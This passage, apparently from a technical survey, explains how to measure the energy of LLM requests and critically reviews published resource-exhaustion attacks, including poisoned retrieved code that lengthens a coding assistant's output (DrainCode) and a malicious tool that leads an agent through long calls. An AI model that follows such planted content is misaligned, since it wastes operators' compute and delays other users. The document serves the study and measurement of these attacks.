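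Measuring only the GPU instead of the whole server can change an attack's amplification factor. Suppose an attack raises GPU energy from 1,000 to 2,000 joules without making the request take longer, and the rest of the server uses 1,000 joules in both cases. The factor is 2 for the GPU but only 1.5 for the server. If the attack had instead doubled the request's duration at constant power, both factors would be 2.

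Measurement boundaries don't explain every disagreement between energy estimates. Two benchmarks of Llama 3.1 70B found roughly 0.28 and 1.7 watt-hours per prompt. Differences in batch size can produce a gap of about that size.

### Google's figure for a Gemini prompt

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of energy use in a commercial service. It reports that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (864 joules) in May 2025.

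| Component | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips while in use | 0.14 Wh |
| Processors and main memory | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines kept ready for the service | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and other data-centre overhead | 0.02 Wh |
| Total | 0.24 Wh |

Google measured power at the machines' power supplies, so the measurement did not depend on NVML. For every machine that served Gemini, including those running small supporting models, it multiplied average power by the time allocated to the service and by the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy of the whole building divided by the energy of the computing equipment. Google's average PUE is 1.09. Google then divided the total energy by the number of prompts. The total is 1.72 times the energy of the active AI chips, and it excludes training, users' own devices and the networks that carry the prompts.

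Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a figure of 0.10 watt-hours to imitate earlier benchmarks. Their full total is 2.4 times as high, partly because the lower figure counts only the AI chips and partly because it comes from only the most efficient tenth of data centres. Counting energy use beyond the chips accounts for a factor of about 1.7 by itself.

Google's published median is the average energy per prompt of a single model. To find that model, Google ranked its models by average energy per prompt and chose the one that served the middle prompt in the ranking. If an attack made 1 percent of a reasoning model's prompts use 100 times the normal energy, that model's average would almost double, but the published median would not change if a different model served the middle prompt.

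Multiplying an attack's extra GPU energy by Google's factor of 1.7 gives a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate of its total electricity use, but the factor depends on the data centre. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry survey in which the average PUE was about 1.56. With that value in place of 1.09, Google's factor would be about 2.5. The factor also includes the energy used by idle machines, which an attack doesn't increase unless the operator adds more of them. Leaving that energy out lowers Google's factor from 1.7 to about 1.6.

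The figure of 0.24 watt-hours is also a poor baseline for judging an attack on a current model, because energy per prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year before May 2025 and Google has since replaced its models.

### Estimates for closed models

Customers of a commercial model cannot read the provider's energy meters, and providers disclose little. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues point out that Altman did not explain what the figure includes, so nobody can compare it with theirs.

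CLEER, which the Sustainable AI Group released in September 2026, estimates the energy of closed models from measurements of open ones. The group tested more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 runs on different hardware and with different batch sizes. It calibrates its estimates for closed models against the few figures that providers have published. For Gemini, which runs on Google's own chips, the estimate starts from Google's published energy figure, so agreement with that figure would confirm very little. The group presents CLEER as a stopgap until providers publish their own measurements.

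An analytical estimator doesn't need measurements of the request at all. The simplest version by Vartziotis and colleagues, for H100-class GPUs, is

energy per output token = 0.52 picojoules × 6 × number of parameters.

Under this formula, a model with 8 billion parameters would use 0.025 joules per token. The formula counts six operations per parameter, the usual figure for training. Generating a token takes about two, so the higher count may partly make up for energy that the formula omits. A fuller version adds 11.68 picojoules for every bit moved to or from the GPU's memory, with correction factors for model size.

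The fuller version came within 5 to 27 percent of published measurements for four models. Vartziotis and colleagues had tuned its correction factors on measurements from the same study, so this match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be on independent data. They advise recalibrating for other hardware or batch sizes, and the correction needed can be large. The simple formula gives 0.022 joules per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Chkir and colleagues measured 3.9 to 5.1 joules per token, around 200 times as much, for Mistral-7B on an A100 that handled one request at a time.

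Even a well-calibrated estimate cannot confirm that an attack raised energy. In its basic form, the calculation is

estimated energy = input tokens × energy per input token + output tokens × energy per output token.

Suppose an attack lengthens the output from 400 tokens to 4,000 while the prompt stays the same and uses negligible energy. At 0.5 joules per output token, the estimate rises from 200 joules to 2,000. At 5 joules per token, it rises from 2,000 to 20,000. The factor is 10 either way because it is the ratio of the token counts. The formula assumes that energy per token stays the same under attack, which is one of the things the tester needs to find out.

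Assuming a fixed energy per token can give badly wrong results. For DrainCode, the attack on programming assistants, this method would have estimated an increase of 200 to 900 percent instead of the measured 49 percent. It would show no increase for an attack that made the GPU use more energy without adding tokens. More elaborate estimators let energy per token grow with the length of the text, but they still distinguish the attack from the baseline only by token counts.

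Token counts also predict energy use poorly across different models. When Yang and Armour ranked models by the number of tokens they generated, 18 to 24 percent of pairs were in the wrong order for energy use, and two models with almost the same token count differed in energy use by a factor of 23. Token counts should be a better guide for one model on one server, though energy per token still changes with output length and batch size.

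An estimate is still useful for judging rough scale, such as whether the extra electricity is likely to cost cents or thousands of dollars. A claim that an attack raised energy use needs a meter reading, which only the provider can supply for a closed model. Researchers without that reading can run the attack on a similar open model and state that the result applies to that model.

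## How output length, context and batch size change the energy of a request

A model's energy per token varies with the length of the answer, the amount of text before it and the number of requests that share each decode step. On one GPU, the same model can use several joules for a token or a tenth of a joule. An attack that lengthens the answer can also change the other two factors, so its effect on energy can be much smaller or much larger than its effect on the token count.

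### A fixed part and a part for each step

Vellaisamy and colleagues describe the energy of a batch as the sum of two parts:

batch energy = fixed energy + N × energy per decode step

N is the number of output tokens per request. The fixed energy covers prefill and setup, which do not depend on answer length. Each decode step adds one token to every request in the batch. Dividing the batch energy by the number of requests gives the request energy, and dividing it by the total number of output tokens gives the token energy.

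In one test, Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with about 1 billion parameters, ran on an H200, a GPU similar to the H100 but with more and faster memory. The GPU processed 16 requests at once, each with a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, and the test program forced every answer to be the same length.

| | 10 output tokens | 512 output tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch energy | 1,190 J | 5,930 J | 5.0 |
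| Request energy | 74 J | 371 J | 5.0 |
| Token energy | 7.46 J | 0.72 J | 0.10 |

The output grew 51 times and the energy only 5 times. These two measurements are enough to work out both parts of the formula. The longer run had 502 more steps and used 4,740 joules more, so

energy per step = 4,740 ÷ 502 ≈ 9.4 J

fixed energy = 1,190 − 10 × 9.4 ≈ 1,096 J

Divided among 16 requests, that is 68.5 joules of fixed energy per request and 0.59 joules for each token:

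token energy = 68.5 ÷ N + 0.59

The fixed energy of a request is 6.85 joules per token when the output has 10 tokens and 0.13 when it has 512. Energy per token falls because more tokens share the fixed energy, but each extra token still adds 0.59 joules to the total. If a paper reported only energy per token, an attack that raised the output from 10 to 512 tokens would look like a tenfold gain in efficiency, although the GPU used five times as much energy.

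The same proportional increase in output can raise energy by different amounts. In this example, lengthening the answers from 10 tokens to 100 multiplies energy by 1.7, and lengthening them from 50 to 500 multiplies it by 3.7. This may partly explain why DrainCode made outputs at least 3 times as long but raised energy by only 49 percent. Those figures would fit a baseline in which at least three quarters of the energy did not depend on output length, which is plausible for an assistant that reads much more code than it writes.

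The formula is least accurate for short answers. Vellaisamy and colleagues fitted it to measurements at 10, 128 and 512 tokens for several combinations of model, batch size and prompt length. The published fits were within half a percent of the measured energy at 512 tokens, but their errors ranged from −28 to +39 percent at 10 tokens. When the 1-billion-parameter model handled one 512-token prompt at a time, the formula gave about 34 joules for a 10-token answer, and the measured value was 24. Vellaisamy and colleagues warn against using the formula outside the measured range. They published no fit for the 4,000-token prompts, so the figure of 1,096 joules is a rough estimate from a line through two points, with no third point to check it against. If the benign answers in an attack test are very short, the tester should measure their energy directly.

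The fixed part of a request's energy does not depend on output length, but it grows with prompt length. For the same model and batch size, the published fit puts it at 277 joules for 2,048-token prompts, about a quarter of the value for prompts twice as long. The likely reason is attention, because its computation grows with the square of the prompt length. The tests used plain research code by default. Switching to FlashAttention-2, a faster way of computing attention, cut energy per token by 52 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model with 16 prompts of 2,048 tokens on an H100. Production servers generally use such methods, so their fixed part is probably smaller and their energy use is probably closer to proportional to output length.

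A long answer uses more energy than a short one but at lower average power, so a graph of the GPU's power could fail to show the increase in energy at all. With four requests on an 8-billion-parameter model, average power was 559 watts when each answer had one token and 273 watts when each had 128, because the GPU spends much of decode waiting.

### Why batching lowers token energy

The requests in a batch share each fetch of the model's parameters. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this sharing on energy use in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*. On an H100, one decode step of a 7-billion-parameter model used 2.66 joules with one request and 9.15 joules with 256. The larger batch produced 256 times as many tokens using 3.4 times the energy, so the energy per token fell from 2.66 joules to 0.036.

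The increase between those two points was nearly a straight line:

energy per step ≈ 2.63 J + 0.025 J × number of requests

The first term is mostly the energy used to fetch the parameters, and the second is the energy each request adds. When a batch contains only one request, almost all the energy goes to work that could be shared among the requests in a larger batch.

Verma found reductions of similar size in complete runs on one H100, using mathematics questions.

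| Model | Batch of 1 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 64 | Reduction from 1 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.03 J | 0.29 J | 0.091 J | 44 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.70 J | 0.32 J | 0.10 J | 47 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.85 J | 0.88 J | 0.30 J | 43 times |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed to lower precision | 8.16 J | 0.60 J | 0.227 J | 36 times |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model | 6.67 J | 0.66 J | 0.21 J | 32 times |

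Verma reports a 43- to 47-fold reduction for all the models, but only the first three rows fall in that range. Most of the reduction comes at small batch sizes. For Qwen3-8B, going from 1 request to 16 cut energy per token by a factor of 15, and going on to 64 cut it by a further factor of 3.

Batching saves less energy as prompts get longer, because each request needs its own prefill and the GPU has to read each request's own KV cache at every decode step. The prefill work and the cache both grow with prompt length. Vellaisamy and colleagues compared a batch of 16 with single requests on Llama-3.2-1B. For 10-token answers, batching cut energy per token by a factor of 6.31 with 512-token prompts but only 1.17 with 4,096-token prompts. For 512-token answers, which spread the prefill energy over more tokens, the factor fell from 11.2 to 3.7.

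Batch size and prompt length together determine how much more energy a longer answer uses. Each comparison in the next table uses the same model and the same 51-fold increase in output.

| Batch size | Prompt tokens | Request energy, 10 output tokens | Request energy, 512 output tokens | Factor | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 24 J | 1,117 J | 46 | 1,093 J |
| 16 | 2,048 | 22 J | 198 J | 9 | 176 J |
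| 16 | 4,096 | 74 J | 371 J | 5 | 297 J |

In a laboratory test that sent short prompts one at a time, the attack would raise energy 46-fold. On a server that batches long prompts, the same increase in output might raise it only fivefold. Both results are correct, but a claim about the server requires a test at its real batch size and prompt length.

### What long contexts and long outputs cost

The context is the text the model takes into account, which is the prompt and the output so far. A longer context raises the energy used per token in two ways. The GPU must read more cache at each step, and the cache takes up memory that other requests could have used, so fewer requests can share the step.

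The earlier KV cache example shows how much the second effect can matter. A full A100 held either 30 requests of 2,000 tokens or 6 of 10,000, and each decode step reads about 80 gigabytes of parameters and cache either way. That is 2.7 gigabytes per token with 30 requests and 13 with 6. At the same power and speed, each token would take five times as much energy with the longer requests.

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on Qwen 3 32B, which can answer with or without long reasoning. The measurements used one B200 GPU, the successor to the H100 and H200 generation.

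| | Conversation | Problem solving with reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output tokens | 627 | 7,035 | 11 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
| Token energy at a batch of 128 | 0.209 J | 0.312 J | 1.5 |
| Token energy at the largest batch | 0.151 J | 0.312 J | 2.1 |
| Energy per response | 95 J | 2,192 J | 23 |

At the same batch size, the longer answers used 1.5 times as much energy per token. The smaller batch increased energy per token by a further factor of about 1.4. These tasks are benign, but an attack that lengthened every answer on the server would probably have a similar effect. An attack on a few requests would reduce the batch size much less.

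Energy per token also rises within a single long answer. Yang and Armour let four reasoning models write up to 128,000 tokens. Energy per token was 2.0 to 4.9 times as high in the last 8,000 tokens as in the first 8,000. The cache stayed nearly full, but the number of requests running at once fell to 19 to 37 percent of its initial level, while power fell only to 78 to 94 percent.

Energy per token can rise even if the batch size stays the same. In tests by Vellaisamy and colleagues with 16 requests and 512-token prompts, a 3-billion-parameter model used 0.337 joules per token for answers of 128 tokens and 1.60 joules per token for answers of 8,192. The output grew 64 times, while the energy per request grew about 300 times, from 43 joules to about 13,100. The plain attention code may have made the rise steeper, but a growing cache should also increase energy per token. A token factor can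 therefore overstate the increase in energy when a short answer follows a long prompt, and understate it when an attack makes the output extremely long.

For contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens, context length has a small effect on decode energy, and the size of the effect depends on the model's design. Chkir and colleagues lengthened the context from 128 to 1,800 tokens, running one request at a time. Energy per token rose by 17 to 18 percent in two models that store separate keys and values for every attention head (one of the parallel comparisons that make up attention). It rose by only 3 to 4 percent in two models whose heads share keys and values, because they have less cache to read. Time per token hardly changed in any of the four models, so latency measurements would not have shown the increase.

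Very long prompts also make prefill expensive. Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, measured prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens, lengths that agents can reach. The model was Mistral-Small-2603, which has 119 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for each token. For one request at a time on two H200s, their fitted formula is

energy in Wh = 0.0766 + 3.47 × 10⁻⁶ I + 9.97 × 10⁻¹¹ I² + 5.67 × 10⁻⁴ O + 8.59 × 10⁻⁹ I × O

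where I is the number of input tokens and O the number of output tokens. The first three terms are the fixed part, now with the prompt length written out. The last two are the energy of the decode steps, which grows with the prompt because each step reads a larger cache.

| Input tokens | Energy with 1,000 output tokens | Energy with 2,000 output tokens | Factor | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
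| 10,000 | 0.77 Wh | 1.43 Wh | 1.8 | 0.65 Wh |
| 200,000 | 7.04 Wh | 9.33 Wh | 1.3 | 2.29 Wh |

Doubling the output multiplies the total energy by a smaller factor after the long prompt than after the short one, but adds 3.5 times as much energy. With 200,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the energy that does not depend on output length is two thirds of the total, so decode no longer uses nearly all the energy. An attack that fills an agent's context with long documents could therefore raise energy use considerably without lengthening any answer.

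Prompt caching would remove much of that energy use, but Krupp and colleagues prevented caching by starting each prompt with a random string. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) reports that prefill used more than 10 millijoules per input token for new prompts of 16,000 tokens and less than 0.5 for repeated prompts that the server had cached.

### Model, hardware and server settings

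Several other choices change energy use by as much as some attacks do, so a tester who changed one of them between the baseline and the attack could mistake its effect for the attack's.

- Larger models use more energy per token, but not in proportion to their size. With one short prompt at a time on the H200, Vellaisamy and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model used 2.5 times as much as the 1-billion-parameter one.
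- A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many groups of parameters. Chung and colleagues found that one with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, used 3.56 times less token energy than an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. Each ran at its most efficient setting, and the advantage can disappear in small batches.
- Newer hardware usually helps. For 10-token answers, the H200 used 0.61 to 0.84 times as much energy as the H100 in Vellaisamy and colleagues' tests of ordinary models.
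- Storing parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 reduced energy by 27 percent on average in 28 comparisons by Yang and Armour, who kept the server full. In small batches, the conversion work can outweigh the saving. At batch sizes of 8 to 16, Chung and colleagues found that the 8-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons.
- Switching on a model's reasoning mode multiplied energy by 3.7 on average in 44 comparisons by Yang and Armour, with no attack involved.

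Request scheduling can have an even larger effect. Delavande and colleagues moved an 8-billion-parameter model from software that handled one request at a time to a server with continuous batching, and energy per request fell from 0.12 watt-hours to 0.0096, a factor of 12.5. When requests arrived every half second, they report 0.0011 watt-hours (4 joules), about 100 times less than the original. But at the idle power of 120 watts that they give for the H100, a GPU uses 60 joules in half a second. If a single GPU served those requests, the 0.0011 figure must leave out most of the energy it used between them. The 12.5-fold reduction is safer to cite, although some of it comes from the server's faster code.

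Limits on GPU power often have no effect on decode. Ma and colleagues set limits from 280 to 700 watts on an H200 and found that throughput changed by less than 3 percent, because the GPU was drawing only 147 to 292 watts. Fixing the GPU's clock at a lower speed saved up to 32 percent of decode energy with almost no loss of throughput. Their software left the GPU idle between operations, so faster serving software might reach the power limit sooner.

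When a large batch of requests produced long outputs, power rose until the 280-watt limit took effect and cut throughput by up to 44 percent. A power limit that doesn't slow the server under ordinary traffic could therefore slow it when an attack lengthens many answers. Energy use would rise less than it would without the limit, but users would wait longer.

### Dividing a batch's energy between requests

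A GPU reports one energy total for everything it runs, so the energy of a single request in a batch comes from a calculation. There are four common ways to do it:

- Equal shares divide the total by the number of requests. The method ignores differences in length.
- Token shares divide it in proportion to each request's tokens. Some versions count only output tokens, and others count input tokens as well, often at a lower weight.
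- Step shares use a record of which requests took part in each step. Each request is responsible for the energy it adds to a step and for an equal part of the energy that all requests in that step share.
- A paired comparison measures the server's total energy twice, once with the attack and once with the clean version of the same request, and takes the difference.

Researchers often judge the first three methods against the Shapley value, a standard from game theory for dividing a shared total. Suppose requests join the batch one at a time, and each is assigned the energy it adds. The first request's share would include the energy used to fetch the parameters, and later shares would be much smaller, so a request's share depends on the order. The Shapley value is a request's average share over all possible orders. Calculating it exactly requires measuring every possible combination of requests,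 which takes 255 runs for a batch of 8 and more than 4 billion for a batch of 32.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving*, did all 255 runs for each of 80 groups of eight requests. Dividing the energy by token share assigned roughly a quarter of it to the wrong requests. The error was about as large under continuous batching as under static batching.

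Luo, Wang and colleagues measured one batch that shows where the errors come from. The batch used 1,324 joules, so an equal share was 165 joules per request. To divide the energy by tokens instead, they counted each output token as five input tokens, a ratio many providers use in their pricing.

| Request | Token share | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 4,157 input tokens, 124 output tokens | 356 J | 127 J |
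| 987 input tokens, 413 output tokens | 228 J | 357 J |

Dividing the energy by token count ranks the two requests in the wrong order. The first had a long prompt, which the GPU processed quickly in parallel. The second stayed in the batch for more than three times as many steps and accounted for part of the energy used in each step.

Step shares were much more accurate than token shares. For batches of 8 to 256 requests under static batching, the errors in step shares added up to 0.4 to 4.3 percent of the batch's energy, compared with 13 to 61 percent for token shares. Continuous batching needs a correction because removing one request changes when the others run. Luo, Wang and colleagues estimate this correction by replaying the scheduler's decisions on a CPU, without further GPU runs.

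The joule figures in the two studies are not directly comparable. Luo, Li and colleagues subtracted idle power before dividing the energy, while Luo, Wang and colleagues left it in, and it made up 24 to 46 percent of their totals.

### The same attack on a quiet server and a busy one

A request's fair share of the energy can differ from the energy that an attack added. In an example with the 7-billion-parameter model, each decode step uses 2.63 joules shared across the batch plus 0.025 joules per request. Sixteen requests start together, and an attack lengthens one answer from 200 tokens to 2,000. The other fifteen need 200 tokens each. The calculation covers only decode and ignores cache growth.

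On a quiet server, the other requests finish after 200 steps and no new ones arrive. The first 200 steps use 3.03 joules each, or 606 joules in all. The attack request then runs alone for 1,800 steps at 2.655 joules each, which adds 4,779 joules, for a total of 5,385.

On a busy server, a new ordinary request starts whenever one finishes, so 15 of them are always running alongside the attack request. Each of the 2,000 steps uses 3.03 joules, for a total of 6,060 joules. In that time, the server completes 150 ordinary requests and the attack request.

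| Method | Quiet server | Busy server |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the attack request | 337 J | 40 J |
| Share by output tokens | 2,154 J | 379 J |
| Share by step | 4,817 J | 379 J |
| Difference between runs with and without the attack | 3,330 J | 45 J |

In the last row, the runs with and without the attack cover the same length of time. On the quiet server, the run without the attack uses 606 joules, and then the GPU sits idle for 1,800 steps of 6.7 milliseconds each, or about 12 seconds. An idle GPU draws 120 watts, so it uses about 1,450 joules in that time even without the attack. On the busy server, the steps take place with or without the attack, so the longer answer adds only 0.025 joules to each of the 1,800 steps.

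The paired comparison measures how much more energy the operator used because of the attack. The other three methods divide energy among requests, and they can overstate or understate the attack's effect. On the quiet server, equal shares assign most of the increase to the 15 ordinary requests. Token shares do the same to a lesser extent, assigning 215 joules to each ordinary request, compared with a step share of only 38 joules. On the busy server, the attack's step share is more than eight times the energy it added, because the share includes part of the energy the operator would have used anyway.

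The busy-server result assumes that the attack used a place in the batch that would otherwise have been empty. If benign requests were waiting for that place, energy use would hardly change, but the server would complete nine fewer of them in the same time (1,800 steps at 200 per request). A paired comparison should therefore also record how many benign requests finished, because the energy per benign request rises if fewer finish for the same total energy.

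The 45-joule increase is hard to measure because it is only 0.7 percent of the busy server's total. If energy varied by 7 percent between runs, as it did between Yang and Armour's repeated benchmark attempts, the tester would need about 700 runs of each kind to distinguish the increase from zero. A longer run with a larger, known number of attack requests is more practical. The tester can divide the difference in energy by that number, as long as the extra requests don't fill the batch or the cache.

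The benign answers also have to be the same length with and without the attack. Even when a model always picks the most likely token, small rounding differences between batches can change its text. If the benign answers were longer in the run with the attack, their extra energy would be wrongly counted as the attack's. Replaying the benign requests with output lengths recorded earlier avoids this, and Luo, Wang and colleagues used this method.

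An operator can't rerun live traffic without the attacker, so step shares are the best of the four methods for finding out which requests are using the energy. The version by Luo, Wang and colleagues updates every request's total in 47 microseconds per step. In the example, the attack request would reach 379 joules on the busy server, about ten times the 38 joules of an ordinary request. But a high total doesn't show that a request is hostile, because a legitimate 2,000-token answer would have the same total.

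## What published attacks measured

Published attack results are hard to compare because the studies used different hardware, output limits and baselines. Comparing tokens, time and energy within one study is safer, and five papers give enough detail to do so. *NMTSloth* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) attacked translation models, and *LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to models that complete sentences or write code. *DRAINCODE* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attacked programming assistants through the existing code they look up. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attacked agents through their tools. *RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) slowed models whose parameters are spread over several GPUs.

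| Attack | GPU | Requests at once | Output limit | Baseline | Energy instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMTSloth | GeForce 1080 Ti | Apparently 1 | 200 or 512 tokens | The same sentence, unchanged | NVML for the GPU, RAPL for the processor |
| LLMEffiChecker | A4500 | Apparently 1 | 200 to 512 tokens | The same text, unchanged | NVML and RAPL |
| DrainCode | A100 | Not stated | 1,024 tokens | The same task with clean code | NVML |
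| Beyond Max Tokens | Eight H200s | 25 | 16,384 tokens per response | The same query with the original tool | GPU power added up over time |
| RepetitionCurse | Up to 32 A800s | Batches of 16,384 prompt tokens | Timed only to the first token | Ordinary conversations | None |

### Early attacks on small models

The earlier figure of 1,370 public translation models with output limits between 500 and 600 tokens comes from a survey by Chen, Liu and colleagues, who checked 1,455 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and found a limit in 1,400 configuration files. They argue that operators can't solve the problem with a low limit, because a limit of 42 would cut off about half the sentences in a large collection of Chinese documents translated into Russian. But the longest sentence in that collection had a length of only 180, so a limit of 250 would probably have cut off none of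 them, and it would have halved the longest output an attack could cause.

Both papers report percentage increases. The next table converts them to factors (an increase of 300 percent is a factor of 4). Each row gives the average for the strongest attack that used the model's parameters and made one small change to the input. The first three rows come from Chen, Liu and colleagues, and the others come from Feng and colleagues.

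| Model | Output limit | Output tokens | GPU latency | GPU energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP, translation | 512 | 28.0 | 20.5 | 16.3 |
| AllenAI, translation | 200 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| T5, translation | 200 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| U-DL, translation | 200 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| LaMini-GPT, sentence completion | 200 | 4.7 | 22.1 | 22.0 |
| CodeGen, programming | 200 | 2.8 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

Latency and energy rose by almost the same factor in every row except the first, so the GPU evidently drew about the same power as before but ran longer. For three of the translation models, the output token count would have been a good guide to both latency and energy.

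For LaMini-GPT and CodeGen, latency rose much more than the token count, probably because the count included prompt tokens that the attack didn't add. Feng and colleagues mention that models of this type return the prompt as part of the output. If LaMini-GPT is given a 35-token prompt and normally writes 8 tokens, an attack that extends the total to the limit of 200 raises the count from 43 to 200, a factor of 4.7. The answer itself grows from 8 tokens to 165, a factor of about 21, which is close to the measured rise in latency.

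The LaMini-GPT results also show why a test needs a control. Feng and colleagues ran four older methods that alter inputs to find wrong answers, without trying to make them longer. One of these raised LaMini-GPT's average GPU latency by a factor of 7.6. The attack raised it by a factor of 22, about three times as much, but much of the slowdown came from the model's tendency to keep writing when its input is unusual. On the translation models, the older methods rarely raised latency by more than about 15 percent.

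The largest increases depend directly on the output limit. Feng and colleagues report a 128-fold increase in output for one input to the Helsinki-NLP model, and the maximum for U-DL is 50-fold. An attack that extended a four-token translation to the limit would produce these same increases (512 ÷ 4 and 200 ÷ 4).

Feng and colleagues seem to have reprinted the earlier paper's measurements of the original attacks. For the three models both papers cover, those results match to two decimal places, although the papers name different GPUs. The papers therefore don't independently confirm each other. Together, they show that a tiny change can multiply the time and energy a small model needs for one request. Neither paper tested a GPU processing many requests in a batch.

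### What changed after 2024

Verbose Images, an attack that Gao, Bai and colleagues published in 2024, made models write longer descriptions of pictures. The descriptions became about 8 times as long on average, and latency rose by a factor of 2 to 24, depending on the model. An average over several models is therefore a poor predictor of the effect on any one of them, especially if some normally write a few words and others a paragraph.

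Absolute increases have since become much larger. An attack on the Helsinki-NLP model could add about 500 tokens at most, whereas the agents in Beyond Max Tokens wrote over 80,000 extra. Ordinary outputs are longer now because many models reason before they answer, so a new attack can have a smaller factor than an old one and still add far more work. With continuous batching, the electricity a request adds also depends less on its length. The early energy factors are a reasonable guide for a small model on a phone or a single GPU, but not for a busy server.

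Engorgio (2024) and LoopLLM (2025) measured success by the share of the output limit that the attack filled. Both attacks typically filled more than 90 percent. LoopLLM, which gets a model stuck repeating itself, reported about 20 percent for earlier attacks. This share is easier to compare across models than an amplification factor because it doesn't depend on how much each model normally writes.

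Liu and colleagues retested Engorgio and found that it does much worse without access to the target model's parameters. Neither attack's original result shows how long other users would wait, but later researchers tested this on shared servers.

### DrainCode's headline figures come from different tests

The survey says DrainCode made outputs 3 to 10 times as long, raised latency by 85 percent and raised energy use by 49 percent. These figures do not come from the same test, so together they are not strong evidence that longer outputs can use little extra energy. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on two sets of programming tasks. In RepoEval, a model completes functions in existing projects, while Odex contains shorter, more varied problems.

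| Model and tasks | Output tokens | Output factor | Latency factor | Energy factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, RepoEval | 314 to 1,024 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| CodeQwen, RepoEval | 457 to 995 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| InternLM2, RepoEval | 352 to 849 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3, RepoEval | 331 to 722 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, Odex | 83 to 890 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| CodeQwen, Odex | 37 to 866 | 23.3 | 14.5 | 16.0 |
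| InternLM2, Odex | 86 to 997 | 11.7 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3, Odex | 48 to 852 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 13.1 |

The 85 percent latency increase and the 49 percent energy increase both come from CodeQwen on RepoEval, where the output only slightly more than doubled. They are the second-smallest latency increase and the smallest energy increase of the eight, although the paper's abstract presents them as maximums. Estimating from CodeQwen's token counts would have given an energy increase of 118 percent, which is too high but far closer to 49 percent than the 200 to 900 percent that the survey's figures imply.

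Most of the variation in the energy factor comes from the baseline. Under attack, every model used between 7,500 and 8,900 joules per request, because outputs were fairly close to the limit of 1,024 tokens. Clean requests used between 472 and 5,511 joules.

Even so, CodeQwen's energy on RepoEval rose less than its output. The possible explanation given earlier was a large fixed energy for reading the prompt. The two measurements imply about 5 joules for each extra token, which leaves a fixed part of about 3,200 joules:

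5,511 − 457 × 5.04 ≈ 3,200 J

That is implausibly high, because a clean request to CodeQwen on Odex, including its output, used only 472 joules with the same setting for the amount of retrieved text.

Differences in measurement conditions are a more likely cause. In another test, Wang, Wu and colleagues attacked CodeQwen with text they had optimised for InternLM2. Compared with the clean baseline, output rose by 33 percent and latency by 30 percent, but energy fell by 35 percent. For those figures to be right, the GPU's average power must have halved, from 248 watts to 124, while the same model did the same kind of work. One of their clean measurements, for DeepSeek-Coder with a different style of prompt, gives 293.5 joules in 0.286 seconds, which is more than 1,000 watts. An A100 draws at most 400. The study's token counts are therefore better evidence than its energy figures.

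Wang, Wu and colleagues also varied the output limit for DeepSeek-Coder on RepoEval:

| Output limit | Output tokens under attack | Energy per request |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 251 | 3,385 J |
| 512 | 488 | 4,036 J |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 8,532 J |
| 2,048 | 1,846 | 14,849 J |

A limit of 256 tokens would make the attacked output shorter than the clean average of 314 tokens but would also cut off some legitimate answers. Doubling the limit from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raised energy use by 74 percent.

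DrainCode shows that poisoned code can push the length of an assistant's output close to its limit while most of its correct answers stay correct. On RepoEval, for example, DeepSeek-Coder's share of correct solutions fell only from 33.1 to 31.9 percent. The experiments were set up so that the assistant would retrieve at least one poisoned piece of code for each task, so they don't measure how often this would happen in practice. Because the batch size is unknown, the results also can't be used to estimate the extra energy on a server with many users.

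### Agents that make many long calls

Zhou and colleagues tested a malicious tool that led the agent through a series of long calls before returning its normal result. They used six models and 464 queries that each needed one tool. The agent ran in a simulator where tools returned placeholder data.

With its original tool, Llama 3.3 70B generated an average of 260 tokens per query on ToolBench, one of the two test sets. Under attack it generated 81,830, or 315 times as many. Across all models and both test sets, this ratio ranged from 66 to 658. The highest value is a ratio of output tokens, not money, although the paper describes it as an increase in cost per query. It comes from Mistral Large, which normally generated only 87 tokens.

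The limits again determined roughly how many tokens the attack used. Six tool calls of 16,384 tokens each would come to about 98,000 tokens, and average totals under attack were between 57,000 and 90,000. Zhou and colleagues also tried limiting the total tokens and tool calls per session. This kept resource use down, but the attack still used as much of the allowance as possible.

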